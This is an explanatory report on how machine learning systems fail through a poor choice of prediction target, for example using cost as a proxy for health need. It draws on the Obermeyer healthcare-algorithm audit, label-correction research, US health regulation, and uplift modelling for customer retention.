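# How Deployed Machine Learning Projects Fail at Problem Formulation Rather Than Model Accuracy

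## From a purpose to a prediction target

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Hospitals, lenders, courts, employers and online platforms use such programs to predict who will fall ill, default on a loan, miss a court date or click on a video. Before anyone can train one, somebody has to turn a practical purpose, such as helping the patients who need it most, into a task that produces a number. This step is called problem formulation. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes it as the choice of what outcome to predict, for whom and from which data. The definition should also include the decision that the prediction is meant to guide, because the same prediction can be useful for one decision and misleading for another. If a project team gets this step wrong but does everything after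 it well, the model can predict its outcome accurately while the people who rely on it still make bad decisions.

### Two patients and one place

Suppose a health insurer runs a programme that gives extra nursing time to patients with complicated illnesses, and it wants to give the last place to the patient who needs it most. The insurer has no direct measure of need, but it has billing records, so its analysts train a model to predict each patient's yearly cost and offer places to the patients with the highest predictions. For simplicity, assume that yearly cost is $2,000 for each chronic condition, multiplied by the patient's access to care. Access is 1 for someone who gets all the care those conditions call for, and less for someone who lives far from a clinic or cannot take time off work.

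| Patient | Chronic conditions | Access to care | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | $8,000 |
| B | 5 | 0.75 | $7,500 |

Patient B is sicker, but a model that predicts cost to the dollar ranks A first, so A gets the place. More data, a better algorithm or a bigger computer would not change this, because $8,000 and $7,500 are correct predictions of cost, which is what the analysts chose to predict. These numbers are invented, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) documents the same pattern in a commercial product that affected millions of American patients.

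In the example, need is the construct, the thing the insurer cares about but cannot observe directly. Yearly cost is the target variable, the quantity the analysts train the model to predict, and the $7,500 in B's record is a label, the recorded value of the target variable for one case. Cost is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for need. Accuracy is how well predictions match the labels on cases not used in training, by whatever score the analysts choose, and the cost model is perfect by any such score.

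A model is calibrated if its predictions match realised values, on average, among cases with the same score. If patients with a predicted cost of $6,000 have bills that average $6,000, the model is calibrated at that score. This can hold separately for patients with full access and for patients with access of 0.75. But a $6,000 bill means three conditions in the first group and four in the second. The model therefore passes a check of calibration by group, even though the patients with poorer access are a third sicker at every score. According to Zhang and Coston, the real product appeared well calibrated by race on cost, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

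Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into computing from the social sciences. They stress that validity is a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence. Cost is a partly valid measure of need. It rises with every added condition and perfectly ranks patients with equal access, but it goes wrong where access differs. Validity is separate from reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same answer when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A swing that large makes it easy to see that a measure is bad. The cost figures in the example are perfectly steady, so their fault is harder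 to spot.

### What training can and cannot score

Most of the systems in question come from supervised learning, the kind of training that uses labelled examples. In the account that Hardt and Recht (2021) give in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, analysts collect n past cases, each a pair of known features x and a label y, and choose a loss function that puts a price on each possible error. Training is then a search, within some family of functions, for the function f with the lowest average loss on those cases:

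R_S(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A low average loss on the training cases, R_S(f), is of little use if the model does much worse on new ones. The expected loss across the whole population the cases came from is R(f), and the difference R(f) − R_S(f) is the generalisation gap. A large gap indicates overfitting, which means the model has learned quirks of its training cases that do not recur. Analysts guard against overfitting by setting aside some labelled cases and scoring the model on those.

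Both quantities contain y, the recorded cost, and neither contains need. One can write down what the insurer would like to know, the expected loss measured against need, and call it R*(f). It splits into three parts:

R*(f) = R_S(f) + [R(f) − R_S(f)] + [R*(f) − R(f)]

If need is measured as the cost of full care, it is $8,000 for patient A and $10,000 for patient B. With loss measured as the error in dollars, the perfect cost model scores zero on the first two parts. The third part is $1,250, the average of no error for A and $2,500 for B. Tests on billing records cannot reveal this error because the $10,000 does not appear in any bill. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) makes the same point about test data in general. When the same process produces the training and test labels, the reported scores measure how well a model predicts the label rather than the true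 outcome.

The philosopher Eran Tal thinks this makes ordinary reports of accuracy misleading to the people who receive them. Doctors know the word from medical measurement, where a biased blood test counts as inaccurate. Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that machine learning researchers instead hold a "label-matching" conception, under which a model is fully accurate if it reproduces every label. Physicists use a stricter standard for atomic clocks. The second is defined by a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can supply, so they estimate how far each clock departs from the definition and include that in its stated uncertainty. One could object that a model only has to fit the associations found in the world, but Tal replies that this confuses the labels with what they stand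 in for. The objection does justify the narrow use of the word, and this report continues to use "accuracy" in that sense, but a doctor who hears "93 per cent accurate" is unlikely to understand it that way.

### Where a formulation goes wrong

The most obvious fault is a label that does not match its construct, such as cost used to measure need or arrest used to measure crime. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in the American justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach object that some arrests are false and that many crimes lead to no arrest. Where police are quicker to arrest members of one group, the model learns that difference from the labels, and testing it on labels from the same police records will not reveal the problem. With this kind of fault, one can at least imagine a better label, as the insurer could count active conditions instead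 of cost.

In other projects the recorded outcome is what people care about, but the decision depends on a different quantity. Tal takes an example from 1995, when a team that included Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was death, and there is no reason to think the deaths were miscounted. A neural network predicted them well, with an AUC of 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) A second algorithm, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one that said asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatics did die less often in the records, because doctors knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where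 aggressive treatment brought their death rate down. A hospital that followed the rule would have withdrawn that treatment from them.

The doctors needed each patient's risk of death if all patients received the same care. In the notation of Zhang and Coston, a model trained on records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome of people with features X under whatever decisions were made about them at the time. The admission decision depends on E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome the same people would have had without the intervention. The two can differ wherever past decisions changed the recorded outcomes, which is called decision dependency. Both are distinct from the uplift, the difference the treatment makes to one patient. Cleaner records would not have helped, because the hospital could have observed the missing outcomes directly only by withholding special treatment from asthmatics with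 pneumonia.

Some purposes are even harder to define because people dispute them or have never fully spelled them out. Passi and Barocas describe an employer who wants personable sales staff but can't say what counts as personable or how to measure it, and so might settle for predicted sales figures, which are easier to monitor. Manner then drops out because the data has no column for it, even though nobody decided it was unimportant. CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to running data projects, makes turning a business goal into a data problem part of the first phase, but gives far too little detail on how to do it. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct target variables, adopts Passi and Barocas's description of this conversion as a negotiated translation, in which the goal shifts along with the task.

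In American university admissions, a model can predict correctly while the purpose it serves remains unsettled. A university can give one needy student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition, or split the money into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students then each pay $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. To do this well, the university needs a model that predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enroll. The model may be right about every applicant, but whether the university should spend its aid this way depends on what the aid is for. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over which measure to use are really disputes about values, and that conducting them in mathematics excludes the people most affected.

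The insurer has the same difficulty, because "need" might mean having the most conditions, being closest to a crisis, or standing to gain the most from a nurse's time. Real care programmes typically assume that the sickest patients gain the most. If extra nursing can help with A's four conditions but not with B's five, an insurer that counts conditions perfectly will still send the nurse to the wrong patient.

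### Proxy labels as a causal diagram

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines most of these faults in one causal diagram, where an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. X stands for the features a model can use, and Z for information that only the human decision-maker has, such as what a caller tells a social worker over the phone. D is the decision, Y* is the construct, and Y is the proxy that the data record in its place. Arrows run from X and Z to D. In many settings, arrows also run from D to both Y* and Y. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the patient's costs (Y) and improve the patient's health (Y*). The paper calls such targets decision-dependent. Estimating the nutrients in a meal involves no such influence, and only measurement error, one of the paper's five biases, is still a concern.

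| Source of bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the construct | Cost in place of need |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Intensive care for asthmatics with pneumonia |
| Selective labels | Labels exist only for cases on which someone decided to act or test | Courts see re-arrest only among defendants they released |
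| Selection bias | Features of the case steered the past decisions | Courts denied bail more often to some groups, and models of re-arrest work less well for them |
| Confounding | Something outside the data drove both the decision and the outcome | A doctor acts on a test result that never reaches the model, and the result also bears on recovery |

Building a model then takes two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose how to estimate Y* from their data, and in the prediction step, they fit a model to that estimate. Test cases check only the prediction step. Developers who think they have skipped measurement have assumed that Y* and Y are equal. This assumption is common in research. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help and found that 66 treated the proxy as the target itself, ignored any information that only the human or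 only the model had, and assumed that decisions don't affect outcomes. Most were laboratory exercises, so the count is evidence of research habits and can't be used as a failure rate for deployed systems.

The two steps also separate formulation faults from more familiar problems. Overfitting belongs to the prediction step, and testing on new cases exposes it. Missing data can do little harm. If a clerk loses one bill in ten at random, the rest still represent the patients, and the estimates are only slightly less precise. Selective labels do more damage because a decision determined which outcomes are missing, and it is often the same kind of decision the model will guide.

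Whether more data can compensate for noise depends on the type of error. Jacobs and Wallach compare two ways of finding out people's heights. Ruler errors fall on both sides of the true height, so averaging many readings brings the estimate closer to it. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by larger amounts, so averaging more profiles doesn't remove the error. Guerdan and colleagues make the same distinction for labels. Uniform random error still allows an unbiased estimate of the construct, but a model trained for accuracy becomes biased when error rates differ between positive and negative cases or vary with the features of the case. The insurer's error varies with access to care, so ten million more bills would only reduce the uncertainty in the model's $7,500 prediction for patients like B.

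The line between bad data and bad formulation is not always clear. A sample may leave out part of the population because of careless collection or past decisions, and people who agree on the facts can classify the same failure differently. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, examine problem formulation and data issues together as threats to validity.

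Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, writing about a model for child-welfare hotlines, proposed a thought experiment that helps with the sorting, which is to imagine an oracle that predicts the proxy perfectly and then list the worries that remain. The two-patient example is a test of this kind. A judge deciding on release before trial who had an oracle for re-arrest would still have to weigh the risk against the value of the defendant's liberty. Economists call such considerations omitted payoffs, and they fall outside the five biases. The diagram also doesn't help when the purpose is disputed, because it contains a single Y*, which people must already agree on. If the insurer's medical director and its actuary mean different things by "need", they will draw different diagrams, with no way to tell from the diagrams which of them is right.

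The four views below of why deployed projects fail differ on where the fault usually lies between the purpose and the finished model, and so on what the people in charge should do. The first is that the label is wrong and relabeling the data repairs the system. The second is that predicting an outcome is the wrong question when the aim is to change it, so the project needs a different question. The third is that some decisions should not rest on a predicted target at all, so prediction should be given up for them. The fourth is that most failures come from data, engineering and inaccurate models, so the same system should be built better.

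## First view: the label is wrong and a better label repairs the system

On the first view, an accurate model that gives bad guidance has learned to predict the wrong label, and the remedy is to train it on a better one. The best-known advocates of this view are the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. With two co-authors, they argue in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that the choice of label is "perhaps the single most important decision" in building a predictor, and that biases in labels can be fixed. On their account, developers can fix a biased product by changing what the model predicts while keeping the same patients, predictors and training procedure. They don't need a new algorithm or a statistical technique for removing race from the inputs.

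Finding a better label requires someone to understand the field, locate the right data and try several versions. Obermeyer and Mullainathan note that private companies already spend heavily on this when they want to predict what customers will do. Neither wants less prediction in medicine. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that people cannot manage millions of health variables unaided, and that the study was meant to show where the problem lay and how to fix it.

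### The commercial algorithm

The product they studied scored patients for care-management programmes like the one in the two-patient example. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. Its developers left race out of the inputs. At the large academic hospital that supplied the data, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for enrolment. For those above the 55th, a primary-care doctor received the patient's details and considered whether the programme would help.

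The researchers obtained the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured, for the years 2013 to 2015. They then compared Black and White patients who had received the same score. In symbols, they asked whether

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

where R is the score and Y is an outcome in the year the score was meant to predict. This is a test of calibration by group, and its result turned on what they put in for Y. With cost as Y, the two sides roughly matched. At the median score, Black patients had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

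The equation did not hold when Y was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, and laboratory tests showed more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The difference in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was large enough to imply a 30% difference in the risk of death.

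As in the two-patient example, equally ill patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Spending on Black patients was lower for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The paper offers two kinds of explanation. The first is that poorer patients have trouble reaching care even with insurance, because of transport, work or childcare. The second is that race affects how doctors and patients interact. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a White doctor.

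The researchers ran a simulation to express the disparity in places on the programme. They compared a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the White patient was healthier, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure measures the size of the disparity, though people often quote it as what a fair algorithm would have produced. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could use in advance, so a retrained model would close only part of the disparity.

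### One dataset, three labels

Cost was an understandable choice of label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is in many datasets and needs no cleaning. It was also the usual choice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But care management mainly works by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to raise spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, is therefore a more natural financial target than total cost. A developer could also predict illness instead of any kind of cost.

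The researchers trained three new models, identical except for the label, on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. For each model, they calculated what share of each outcome came from patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
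|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper describes the three models' predictive performance as notably similar. Across the models, no outcome measure varies by more than 4.4 percentage points, while the Black share of the group nearly doubles. The description slightly overstates the similarity, since the model trained on conditions captures about a quarter less of total cost than the cost model does. It fits avoidable costs better, where the conditions model captures 18.2% and the total-cost model 18.7%. An insurer interested only in preventing expensive crises would therefore have lost almost nothing by predicting illness instead of total spending.

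The researchers call this effect label choice bias. To test for it, they take two models trained on different labels, set a threshold t that selects groups of similar size, and ask whether

P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t)

where R and R′ are the two scores. An analyst can run this test without knowing anybody's true need. The price is that it can only reveal that two labels disagree about whom to help. Deciding which of them is closer to need takes an argument about what the programme is for, and the paper's argument rests on the developers' own assumption that the sickest patients gain the most from it.

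Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and had more information than the algorithm, but they did little to correct the bad score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling the same number at each score level by lottery would have made the figure 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%, and ignoring the cost score in favour of predicted conditions would have raised it to 29.2%. Administrative rules also affected who could join, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that a human reviewer will make up for a badly chosen target.

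### Repairing the product

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, with which they had no financial ties. The company repeated it on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two groups then retrained the model together. They kept the sample, predictors and training process but changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

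This is the strongest evidence for the first view because it comes from the company's own model and a large dataset. However, the researchers measured success in chronic conditions, and health was one of the two components of the new label, so some improvement was to be expected. The 84% figure is based on who would rank higher on a retrained score, not on what happened to any patient, and the paper describes the release of a better product as a plan. Obermeyer's team also offered other organisations free help with removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation that paid for the research.

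Because the original records are confidential, the researchers released synthetic data with similar statistical properties. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom*, audited those data again with a method that looks for errors hidden by averages. It sorts patients into "pockets" whose records predict similar levels of illness, then checks the average error in each pocket on separate data. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and found almost no error overall, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But the score predicted an average of 0.78 too few conditions for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and too many for patients in every healthier pocket.

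The audit also separates two reasons why a score might disadvantage Black patients. Almost half of Black patients' records fell in the hypertension pocket, against a third of White patients', so Black patients were more exposed to an error that affected everyone there. Within that pocket, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Correcting only the shared error would leave this gap in place.

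Modenesi and colleagues then compared two simple models that differed only in their label. Switching the label from cost to health shrank the gap between Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. That is a reduction of about 78%, close to the manufacturer's 84%. The switch also removed a gap that nobody had been looking for, in which the cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. These figures come from synthetic records and don't measure the original patients, but they show that the effect of the label holds with a different model and a stricter audit.

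### The new label is a proxy too

A count of chronic conditions is closer to need than a bill is, but it is still a proxy. A condition enters the records when a doctor diagnoses it, and people with fewer doctor visits get fewer diagnoses. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Unequal access to care, which distorted the cost label, can therefore distort the health label too.

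The 2019 finding holds despite this objection. If poor access hid more of the Black patients' conditions, the true difference in illness at a given score was larger than the recorded one. The laboratory results also support the finding, since a blood-sugar reading does not depend on a doctor's judgement, although a doctor still has to order the test. The objection is a more serious problem for the repair, because a model retrained on recorded conditions will reproduce any omissions in the records. Modenesi and colleagues concede that their audit could not detect such an error. They could audit the cost score only because they had a better outcome to compare it with.

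The most direct way to fix the label is to collect one that does not depend on a doctor's judgment. In 2021 Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Obermeyer and Mullainathan, published a study that did this for knee pain. Black patients with osteoarthritis report more pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or radiologists may be grading the wrong features. The standard grading scale is decades old, and its developers based it on White British patients.

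A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not have settled the question, because it would have missed anything the scale misses. Pierson's team instead trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain score each patient had reported for that knee, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. Black patients' pain scores were worse by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. According to National Academies slides on the study, adjusting for the radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of that gap, while adjusting for the network's prediction accounted for 43%. Since the network's only input was the image, the pain it could predict probably had a cause in the knee. To check that the network was not simply recognising patients' race from the X-ray, the team tested it within racial groups, where it still predicted pain better than the standard grade.

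The network was not very accurate. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. It was useful mainly because of its target, and to a lesser degree because of the range of patients it learned from. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's advantage over the standard grade in explaining the racial gap fell by about half. In a simulation where surgeons used the network's measure of severity instead of the standard one, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement rose from 11% to 22%. Pierson's team had no data on how surgeons would use the tool or whether the additional operations would relieve pain, and they could not say which features of the knee the network was using.

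According to the slides, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading attached, but X-rays paired with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find. In this case, a publicly funded study had already collected thousands of patients' accounts of their knee pain. A developer who starts from billing records has no comparable label to use instead.

### Correcting a label that nobody can replace

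Where a better label does not exist, statisticians can try to describe how the recorded one goes wrong and work backwards. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this for diabetes. Their model gives each person an unobserved severity s, which depends on features such as age and weight. The person has diabetes if s is at least 0, and has a diagnosis only if

s − t − e ≥ 0

Here t is a threshold that is higher for people without insurance, and e is a small adjustment for personal habits, such as how readily someone visits a doctor. The computer fits the model to recorded diagnoses but calculates the chance that a person has the disease, meaning that s is at least 0.

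Suppose 10% of insured people and 10% of uninsured people have diabetes. If 16% of cases among the insured and 29% among the uninsured are undiagnosed, the records will show rates of 8.4% and 7.1%. A model trained on diagnoses will then predict lower risk for uninsured people. Dividing each recorded rate by the share of cases diagnosed, 0.84 for the insured and 0.71 for the uninsured, brings both back to 10%.

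Mikhaeil and colleagues could check their version because they used a national health survey that measured blood sugar directly. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, especially for the uninsured. The corrected model came close to one trained on true disease status. But the correction needs the hurdle t, which diagnosis records alone cannot supply, so the researchers took it from public health studies that had tested people for undiagnosed diabetes. Crime has no equivalent of a blood test, so any correction of arrest records rests on assumptions that nobody can check. Earlier methods, which reweight training cases or adjust the loss function, also depend on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the labels.

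An easier but partial remedy is to withhold information from the model. In the diabetes data, uninsured people get fewer diagnoses, so a model given insurance status lowers its estimate of their risk. Removing the insurance column improves its predictions of actual diabetes. The usual advice that more information can only help holds for predicting the recorded label, but not for predicting the disease itself. However, it is hard to know which columns to remove.

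Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose a way to choose a predictor's inputs. Developers who want to predict from text, such as job or university applications, usually have a language model convert it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the content. The embedding captures almost everything in the text, including things that should not affect the prediction. Isley and colleagues instead ask experts what they look for, turn the answers into a rubric, and have a language model score each application on every item. The predictor uses only those scores.

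They tested the idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then corrupted the labels on purpose, adding an average of b points to each man's score and subtracting b points from each woman's. To measure the resulting bias, they made a male and a female version of every application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and took the average difference in predicted score. For a model trained on ordinary embeddings, their formula gives

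bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The first number is the bias before any corruption, which slightly favoured women. The 0.912 reflects how strongly the embeddings encode gender. At b = 2.5, the highest level tested, an application gains about 3.9 points by appearing to come from a man, and a policy of admitting the top 20% admits almost no women. Deleting the gender cues was not enough, because a model could still predict applicants' gender from the edited text with an AUC of 0.81.

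The rubric had 396 items, most of them about grades and courses and the rest about work history, essays and letters of recommendation. Models trained on it showed practically no bias at any level of corruption, and the classes they selected had the highest true scores of any method tested. However, the ordinary embeddings predicted the corrupted labels more accurately, so a developer who followed the standard practice of testing on held-out labels would have picked the worse model.

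The test conditions favoured rubrics. Admissions staff from the same programme both helped write the rubric and produced the scores used as the truth, so the two were likely to agree. The researchers also injected a bias that depended only on gender. In the hospital case, the error depended on access to care, which affects the diagnoses and procedures that any sensible medical rubric would include. Isley and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If women do more public service and the labels undervalue women, a model can learn to underweight public service, even though it is a legitimate item on the rubric.

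### What vendors and regulators have done since

Nobody seems to have counted how many care-management products still predict cost, but many appear to. An article in the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) criticises many vendors' models for explaining "who was expensive" instead of finding patients whose health is about to worsen, but it also recommends estimating future cost alongside disease severity. One vendor's slides for a RE-WORK conference on AI in healthcare claim that its model has neutralised the racial bias in "common cost-based risk models" and predicts cost ten times better than a standard alternative.

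California has designed a tool that goes further, though as of July 2025 the state's health department had not decided whether to adopt it as policy. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes the tool, which the department built for Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It consists of five models for adults and five for children, none of which has cost as its target. Some predict adverse events in physical or mental health, one in each set predicts social risk, and others predict that a person with known health risks will fail to get recommended care. This last target is an unusual answer to the access problem, because a lack of medical visits, which older scores treated as a sign of low risk, can now put someone in the top tier. Among adults, it became one of the main reasons for a high-risk rating.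 The models still use only claims and eligibility records, so they have no data on an illness that never led to a claim.

Federal rules give developers little reason to do the same. In 2024 the US health department, HHS, issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that forbids health programmes to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patient care. According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the rule covers tools for determining eligibility and managing disease. HHS explained in a letter that programmes must take reasonable steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. This duty depends on a model's inputs, although the fault in the 2019 product was in its output. That product would have been covered because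 it used age and sex, but a cost model without any of the listed inputs would face only the general ban on discrimination.

Health programmes had to comply by May 2025, although the American College of Radiology warned that a reorganisation at HHS had made its enforcement plans unclear. In June 2026, after a court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, HHS promised to keep enforcing its protections on race, age and disability. The following month, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, a separate set of civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding. Under a disparate-impact standard, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. HHS will now consider statistical disparities only as part of the evidence for intentional discrimination. Using a cost label is unlikely to qualify as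 intentional discrimination, since developers chose it because it was convenient and usual.

Disclosure rules are also being cut back. Developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified health-record software have had to give users detailed information about those tools, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. ONC, the federal office in charge of certification, proposed to remove these "model card" requirements entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Its subsequent *HTI-5 Final Rule* removes or revises many of the programme's requirements for developers. Even in full force, the model card requirements made developers describe their tools but did not stop them from predicting cost.

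## Second view: predicting an outcome is the wrong question when the aim is to change it

On the second view, the insurer would still be asking the wrong question even with a better label. It needs to know how much a nurse's time would change each patient's health, but a forecast only estimates what will happen to the patient. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue this in a working paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They regard a new predictive model in a court or benefits office as a change of policy because it alters what officials do, so its designers should start from the decisions it will inform and the outcomes those decisions affect. They say it is still more common to train on all past records without accounting for what anyone did at the time.

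### Three quantities and two customers

Suppose a phone company wants to stop customers from leaving and has a discount to offer. Let Y be 1 if a customer leaves and 0 if the customer stays, and let X be what the company knows about the customer beforehand. The three quantities from the pneumonia example apply here too:

- E[Y | X] is how often customers with features X left in the past, whether or not they got a discount.
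- E[Y(0) | X] is how often they would leave if the company did nothing. This is their baseline risk.
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] is their average uplift from the discount.

| Customer | Chance of leaving without the offer | Chance of leaving with the offer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 points |
| K | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 points |

A company that ranks customers by risk gives its last discount to J rather than K. If it has 100 customers of each type and 100 discounts, it keeps 2 customers who would otherwise have left, whereas giving the discounts to customers like K would have kept 20. A more accurate forecast would not change the ranking, because the risk estimates are already exactly right.

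Past decisions can make the ranking worse. Suppose that last year the company gave the discount to a random half of the customers like K and to nobody like J. In its records, 80% of customers like J left, and so did 30% of customers like K, which is halfway between the 40% who leave without the discount and the 20% who leave with it. A model trained on those records learns E[Y | X] and underestimates K's baseline risk, because the discount lowered the recorded rate. This decision dependency can mislead even a company that only wants to know who is at risk.

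### What the records must contain

Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the discount, so estimates of baseline risk and uplift always rest on comparisons between people. Liu and colleagues list the usual assumptions. The first is that each person's recorded outcome is the one they would have under the recorded decision, and that a decision about one person doesn't affect anyone else. This fails if J hears about K's discount and leaves in annoyance. The second, called overlap, is that people with any given features had some chance of either decision. If the company never offered a discount to anyone like J, its records contain no evidence of how such customers respond to one.

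The third assumption, unconfoundedness, causes the most trouble. It requires that, among people with the same recorded features, the decision be unrelated to how they would have fared under either choice. Suppose sales staff gave discounts to customers who sounded angry on the phone, and nobody recorded the anger. Customers with the discount might leave more often than those without it, even though the discount made them less likely to leave. A company can meet this assumption by giving out discounts at random. Without an experiment, it has to argue that its records include everything relevant that the staff knew, which the records cannot confirm.

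If the assumptions hold, analysts can in principle estimate baseline risk as the average outcome among similar people who did not get the action, and uplift as the average among similar people who did, minus baseline risk. To estimate baseline risk alone, they need only enough similar people who did not get the action.

### Retention offers and student reminders

Some of the best evidence for the second view comes from marketing, where companies can randomise offers cheaply. In *Retention Futility* (2018), the marketing professor Eva Ascarza challenged the common practice of aiming retention offers at the customers most likely to leave. She used two field experiments to estimate how customers with different histories respond to an offer. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices. In the other, a mobile operator in the Middle East texted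 some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up.

According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, targeting customers by response instead of risk lowered churn, the share of customers who leave, by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers increased churn. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that these comparisons are simulations based on the two companies' data. The customers and their responses were real, but the gains are estimates of what differently targeted campaigns would have achieved.

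An offer can drive customers away by drawing their attention to the bill. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, studied a phone company that encouraged customers to switch to a different plan. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* reports that, among the study's 65,000 South American users, 10% of those the company contacted left, compared with 6% of those it did not contact. Some of the contacted customers realised how much they were spending and left, and others may have started to look at competitors. It is best not to contact customers like these, and even a model that predicts departures perfectly cannot identify them.

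Uplift can also be measured on a badly chosen outcome, which is the problem the first view describes. If keeping J is worth $1,000 to the company and keeping K is worth $50, the discount earns an average of $20 from J and $10 from K, even though it has a much larger effect on whether K stays. Lemmens and Gupta (2020), in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, therefore rank customers by the profit an offer adds after its cost. They report that this made campaigns significantly more profitable in two field experiments.

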